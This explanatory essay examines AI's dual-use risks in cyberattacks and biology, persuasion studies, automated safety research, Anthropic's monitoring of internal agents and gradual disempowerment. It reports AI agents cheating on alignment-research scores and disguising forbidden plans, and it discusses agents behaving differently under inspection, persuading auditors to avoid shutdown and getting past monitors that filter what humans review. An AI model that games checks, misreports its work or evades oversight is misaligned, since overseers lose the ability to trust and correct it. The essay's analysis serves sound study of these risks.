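Cannon and tanks changed how armies fought on land, but they didn't help anyone spread disease. A single AI model, by contrast, can look for flaws in software, answer questions about viruses and suggest new molecules, for either an attacker or a defender. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives an example of how easily one use turns into the other. Researchers took a drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it seek them out, and within hours they had tens of thousands of candidate poisons.

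Electricity and computing also had uses in many fields, but their dangerous uses arrived one field at a time, so governments had years to deal with each danger before the next. Computers helped design hydrogen bombs from the 1940s. The first worm to disrupt much of the internet came in 1988, and another worm, Stuxnet, damaged Iran's centrifuges about two decades later.

### What breadth adds

Suppose AI opens a dangerous interval in five fields at once, meaning a period when attackers have a new ability and defenders haven't caught up. If each field has an independent 10% chance of disaster during its interval, the chance of at least one disaster is

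1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Five intervals spread over fifty years would also give 41% if each still had a 10% risk. Spreading them out helps only if people learn from one to the next. If each interval were half as risky as the one before it (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total would be about 18%. When all five start together, people have little time to apply the lessons of one field to another, and the fields compete for the same legislators, experts and money.

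The 41% is also correct only if the risks in different fields are independent. But thieves might steal a powerful model and publish it without safeguards, which would raise the risk in every field. Suppose the chance of such a theft is 10%, and each field's risk is 55% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The average risk per field is still 10%, but the overall risk is no longer 41%.

| Invented case | At least one disaster | Three or more disasters |
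|---|---|---|
| Five independent risks of 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| The same average risk, partly from a shared cause | 30% | 6% |
| One cause behind all five disasters | 10% | 10% |
| Independent risks, with one field's risk halved | 38% | 0.6% |
| Independent risks, with every field's risk halved | 23% | 0.1% |

A shared cause makes at least one disaster less likely, but it makes several together about seven times as likely. That could be worse, because a country fighting an epidemic would struggle to restore its power grid. The comparison also assumes that the average risk in each field stays the same. If each field's risk were instead 10% without a theft and 55% with one, the chance of at least one disaster would rise to 47%.

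The last two rows show why a shared defense is valuable. AI companies can protect many fields at once by refusing dangerous requests, watching for misuse and banning customers. But if such a defense had a one in five chance of failing completely, the 23% in the last row would rise to 26%, and a failure would remove the protection from all five fields at once.

Companies disagree about how good these safeguards are. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for models like its Claude Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI judged its own safeguards good enough to release GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick independently had an 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have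 about an 83% chance of getting at least one past the refusals, though OpenAI has other protections behind them.

These safeguards don't apply to open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open models trail closed models in cyber abilities by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

### Cyberattacks

The UK's AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers. Attackers must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

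According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's two simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed the other, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Such attacks are cheap to try. AISI estimates that a full run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model that got about as far as Anthropic's best model of seven months earlier.

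AISI's networks had no active defenders or defensive software. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. These results therefore show that AI can take over a small, poorly defended network once it gets inside, but not that it could beat a bank's security team.

OpenAI tested Astra on better-protected targets and rated its cyber abilities "Critical", the first time it has given a model that rating. A model qualifies if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. A hardened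 browser has strong built-in protections, but unlike a monitored network, it has no staff who can notice an intruder and respond.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but an outside test also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers attacks on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15% for Sol.

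### Finding flaws and fixing them

The most encouraging evidence for defenders comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that months earlier, AI-written bug reports were mostly known for wasting programmers' time. Mozilla then used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 security flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla's claim that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. If that is right, Firefox could pass the point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model after which better tools help defenders more than attackers.

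Mozilla pays engineers who know its code, and Firefox normally updates itself, but much of the world's software has neither advantage. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an effort to find flaws in important software before attackers do. In about a month, Anthropic and some 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated serious. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious.

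Repairs have been much slower. The May figures below come from Openwall (2026), a computer-security site that copied Anthropic's public count, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). Both sets cover open-source flaws of every severity.

| Date | Flaws reported | Known repairs | Share repaired | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| November 2, 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

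The share of flaws repaired doubled, but the number left unrepaired almost tripled. Anthropic probably misses some repairs, because maintainers don't always announce them. Still, some maintainers have asked it to report flaws more slowly because they can't keep up. People also have to check the findings before maintainers receive them, so five months into the project only 9.8% had reached a maintainer, according to the security company VulnCheck.

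In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can repair flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. After Anthropic's May update, he complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Anthropic says it is withholding them because attackers could use them before users are protected.

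Organizations that fix their own systems seem to do better. Anthropic reports that its customers used another model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AISI spent two weeks using AI to check a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several problems, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. But a patch protects only the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts.

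Serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds in open-source software take about two weeks to repair on average. If defenders have four to seven months before open models catch up, Mozilla has plenty of time, but a hospital that runs old equipment and can't easily shut it down for an update has far too little.

### Biological attacks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little lab experience worked with a harmless virus on tasks that model how scientists build a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human guidance.

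The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn to handle cells more easily by watching than by reading.

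AI seems to help much more with work on paper or on a computer than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biological computer tasks as novices with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. But someone with a good plan still has to do the laboratory work, and most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed at that stage. Laboratory work may be less of a barrier than their trial suggests, since AISI also says novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help.

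The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and there is little newer evidence. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compared how well its new model and a rival's helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. It concluded that neither gave material help. But Reflection's trial was small, one result was an outlier, and nobody did laboratory work.

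Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to benefit more, because they can ask better questions and recognize bad answers. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. A trial of novices doesn't measure how much such a model would help a small team with training and equipment.

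No one knows exactly how help in the laboratory translates into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the wet-lab trial found a fivefold improvement. This estimate is their judgment, since no one has data on how often skilled people try to start epidemics.

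### Vaccines and early warning

AI helps the people who fight diseases too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Chan and colleagues also describe a model that designed more stable versions of a surface protein from H5N1 bird flu, which can make better vaccines. Researchers then confirmed the improvement in the laboratory.

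Designing a vaccine takes only a small part of the time needed to protect people with it. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so even instant design would have saved only days. American regulators authorized the vaccine that December, and it took until about the end of October 2021 for half of the world's people to get a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine. AI could save more time by helping scientists prepare vaccines before an outbreak, but researchers would still have to wait to see which trial participants get sick, and factories would have to make billions of doses.

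Earlier warning may be worth more. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak 15 days sooner means finding it at an eighth of the size. On December 30, 2019, HealthMap, an automated system that scans online news and posts, flagged the pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Human editors at the disease-reporting network ProMED sent out a warning the same night, so automation saved little time. Many governments then did very little for weeks, and an earlier warning would not have changed that.

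The table compares the two fields. The times are rough, and a determined government could beat some of them.

| | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing an attack | Hours or days for a poorly defended network | Months or years, mostly laboratory work |
| Designing a defense | About two weeks for a serious open-source flaw | Days for some vaccines |
| Putting the defense into use | Days to years, depending on the owner | About a year for trials at COVID-19 speed, and longer for production |

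In software, the slow steps mostly hold back defenders, because attackers don't need anyone's approval or a volunteer's free time. In biology, physical work holds back both sides, which is probably the main reason AI hasn't yet made biological attacks much easier. Laboratory robots could change this. Chan and colleagues report that scripts written by an OpenAI model correctly directed a robot to assemble DNA. Faster laboratory work would probably help attackers more than defenders, since an attacker might need only one batch of a contagious virus, while defenders need enough vaccine for whole populations.

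A head start also protects software better than biology. AI companies can hold back a general model while software makers repair their code, but many specialized biological tools are already public. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Even when a company does control access to a model that creates dangers in both fields, a six-month delay would give Mozilla time to fix hundreds of flaws but would not be long enough to test and produce a new vaccine.

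### Dangers without an attacker

AI could also reduce some dangers that nobody is trying to cause. It can help astronomers spot asteroids, geologists watch volcanoes and doctors notice a natural outbreak. These benefits don't depend on defenders outpacing an attacker, although some of the tools could also do harm. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a method for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one toward it, and much research on natural viruses would be useful to somebody making a weapon.

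These benefits would barely reduce extinction risk, because Ord's estimates of natural risk are so low. On his figures, even if AI also removed the risk from natural pandemics, total risk would fall by only about 0.02 percentage points per century. An increase in the risk from engineered pandemics from 3.33% to 3.36% would more than cancel that gain. AI has little left to do about large asteroids, because astronomers have already found more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometer wide.

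Natural pandemics matter much more at lower death thresholds. Epidemics were 15 of Steinhardt's 85 catastrophes. If they make up the same share of events that kill 1% of humanity, his 2% annual rate implies about a 0.35% chance each year of an epidemic that large, or about 30% per century. If AI halved the annual rate, the risk would fall to about 16% per century. AI could then add a new danger of up to about 16% per century without raising the overall chance of losing 1% of humanity. The benefit is probably smaller, because many of the epidemics in Steinhardt's data happened before modern medicine, which has already removed part of the risk.

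## What changes when a technology acts on the institutions meant to contain it?

A vaccine that AI helps design protects nobody until regulators approve it and people trust it enough to take it. Societies have contained most dangers through institutions such as regulators. Inspectors tested boilers, courts made companies pay for harm, scientists traced birth defects to thalidomide, and governments signed treaties on nuclear weapons. Voters could press for action when they understood the evidence. Unlike these earlier technologies, AI can do some of the institutions' own work, such as writing an inspector's report.

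These institutions can use AI for their work or for advice, and people can use it to deceive them. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators used AI agents to read transcripts that other AI agents had partly falsified. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers whose brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. AI could also help treaty inspectors compare satellite photographs, but inspectors can't count copies of a program the way they count missile silos.

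The danger and the means of containing it therefore change together, and a rough formula shows why that matters:

catastrophes = dangerous events × share that institutions fail to contain

Suppose ten dangerous events occur per century and institutions fail to contain 1% of them, which gives an average of 0.1 catastrophes per century. If AI doubles the number of events but halves the failure rate, the average stays at 0.1. If AI doubles both, it rises to 0.4.

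### Printing, radio and computing

Earlier technologies also changed the institutions that governed them. In the 1450s printers in Mainz produced indulgences for the Catholic Church, which also policed what people could read. After 1517, Martin Luther's supporters printed his attacks on indulgences faster than officials could suppress them. By the time the pope issued a list of banned books in 1559, much of northern Europe had left the Church.

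Radio changed how voters judged politicians. The economist Maria Adena and her colleagues compared German districts that had good radio reception with districts that had poor reception. While the democratic government controlled political broadcasts, radio slowed the Nazis' gains. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the stations, radio began to help his party within weeks.

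Computing changed what courts accepted as proof. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, many because an accounting system called Horizon showed missing money. English courts presumed a computer worked properly unless there was evidence that it didn't, and defendants could rarely get the records they needed to challenge that presumption. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls.

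Earlier technologies, then, have also weakened the people who were supposed to judge them. AI differs partly in degree, because it can affect all these institutions at once and tailor its arguments to each person. It also differs in kind, because it could do the institutions' work itself. Horizon supplied wrong figures, but people still brought the charges, argued the cases and reached the verdicts. AI could do any of these tasks, and the same model could serve the company, its regulator and the court. Unlike a printing press, an AI agent can also behave differently when it detects an inspection.

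### Persuasion and public judgment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for research time and could win £1,000.

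The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. After about eight hours of coaching, the debaters were still less persuasive than AI. But when the researchers limited AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them.

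In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also paid volunteers, and few voters would give a campaign 14 minutes. These results are therefore weak evidence that AI could control an election.

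More worryingly, participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Juries and voters can't do their jobs well if they have the same difficulty.

The same kind of conversation can make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported on 2,190 Americans who talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true. But as with German radio, the effect depends a lot on who gives the instructions. The researchers had told the model to argue against the conspiracy theories, and Hackenburg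 and colleagues cite other work in which AI persuaded people to adopt them.

The audience that matters for catastrophic risk may be quite small, such as the few auditors or executives an AI system would need to persuade to avoid being shut down. The experiments didn't test experts judging questions in their own field, but AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about an issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). This suggests that expertise gives only modest protection.

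### Safety research by AI

AI can also do some of the research that makes AI safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in smaller models, including lying under pressure and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them. Each test took about half an hour of training on one processor, and the agents could work for up to 48 hours.

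The score measured what share of the gap to perfect behavior a method closed. For example, if a model told the truth 60% of the time and training raised that to 80%, the method closed half the gap. The researchers combined several tests using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one test showed no improvement.

The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On the seven faults these participants worked on, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the participants received $150.

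That comparison favors the agents, as the paper acknowledges. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The researchers' checks also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). Usually the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Opus 4.8 also confirmed which suspected cases were cheating, so the true figure could be higher if the model tends to miss its own cheating.

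A preliminary trial tested whether an older, weaker model could help make a newer one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a safety test. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. This is encouraging because people will need such help if AI becomes too capable for them to evaluate alone.

But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research involves judgments that are hard to check. Automated researchers could then make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would wrongly believe that a dangerous system was safe. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to such work.

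### AI companies that depend on AI

AI companies are part of the system that contains AI's risks, since their staff test models and decide when to release them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the 26% figure, so it isn't an independent measurement.

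In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

No staff could read everything that 30,000 agents do, but people who see only what an AI monitor sends them can't catch what it misses. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of serious cases and human reviewers miss 20%. If both independently check every case, only 1% get past both (5% × 20%). If people see only the cases the monitor sends them and have to confirm each one, a case gets through whenever the monitor or the reviewer misses it, which happens 24% of the time (5% + 95% × 20%). Anthropic's real system is better than the second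 arrangement in one respect, because its monitor can block actions by itself.

The pressure to automate checking will probably grow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck now that Claude writes so much code. Some of the extra effort goes to safety. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research and about 12% of that used for research AI carried out.

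Outside reviewers can still contradict a company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company's August report that the risk of catastrophe was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

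Outside review has its own weaknesses. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the company's heavy redactions from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details could help other developers speed up. He may be right, but without those details, the public has to trust METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's AI, mostly to analyze data, which would mean it relied partly on the technology it was evaluating.

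### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern from AI companies to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need employees, who buy things with their wages. In the United States, pay for labor has been around 60% of the economy for over a century. If AI did most of this work more cheaply, governments and companies would have less reason to serve people, and those that kept people in charge might lose to rivals that let AI take over.

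Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live mainly on oil revenue, where governments need less tax from citizens and citizens tend to have less influence over the government. Governments also depend on soldiers, who can refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A government with automated forces might not face such a refusal.

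Obvious remedies could make the problem worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

History supports this argument only in part. Slaveholders depended completely on the work of enslaved people and still treated them horribly, so being needed is not enough to protect people. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. It was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its workers, but its example suggests that good institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' money less. Retired people keep their political influence because they vote.

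The argument also assumes that AI will eventually replace most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues don't put a probability on their scenario, but they think it could end in extinction if people could no longer afford land, energy and food, much as engines displaced horses. Well before that, weaker institutions could raise the risk from pandemics and nuclear crises, because governments would be under less pressure to protect people.

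### The case for resilience

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Resilience doesn't require predicting the exact disaster. Spare hospital beds help whether an epidemic is natural or engineered, and backup power helps whether a blackout comes from a hacker or a solar storm.

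They also expect people to remain necessary, because when machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do, such as controlling AI. If they are right, institutions will continue to depend on people, and the mechanism behind gradual disempowerment will be much weaker.

The disagreement is therefore partly about who will do the controlling. Anthropic's figures give some support to each side, since people still supervise the research but AI does most of the monitoring. Labor's share of the economy is a longer-term test. A share that stays near 60% as AI spreads will favor Narayanan and Kapoor, while a steady fall toward zero will make Kulveit and colleagues much more credible.

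Resilience works only for harms that leave a functioning society behind, and it relies on hospitals, courts and governments to help people recover. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these institutions will stop serving people. Resilience is still a sensible policy for either future, provided that governments also try to prevent disasters from which nobody could recover.

### Checks that don't depend on AI

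People can check some of what institutions do without trusting any AI system.

| Function | A check without AI | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | Hand counts of randomly chosen paper ballots | Lies that influenced voters |
| Inspecting weapons and data centers | Site visits, physical counts and power readings | Copies of software elsewhere |
| Deciding court cases | Witnesses and original paper records | Errors in records that exist only on computers |
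| Approving medicines | Trials that compare groups of patients | Rare or slow harms |
| Overseeing AI agents | People reading randomly chosen transcripts | False entries and dangers that readers don't recognize |

Random samples are powerful because they don't let an AI system decide what people see. Suppose voting machines report that a candidate won 55% of the vote, but the true figure was 50%. If officials count 1,000 randomly chosen ballots by hand, the sample has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing 55% or more. Similarly, if one AI transcript in 1,000 contains something dangerous, people who read 3,000 chosen at random have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous transcript.

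Other functions are much harder to separate from AI. No physical test can show whether an advanced system has safe aims, and a voter can't recheck every claim in a long conversation. The checks in the table also need skilled people, whose skills can fade. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Working without the AI, the doctors found growths that could become cancerous in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. Other changes at the centers could explain some of the drop, but a hospital that wants its doctors to be able to check the AI may have to make them practice without it.
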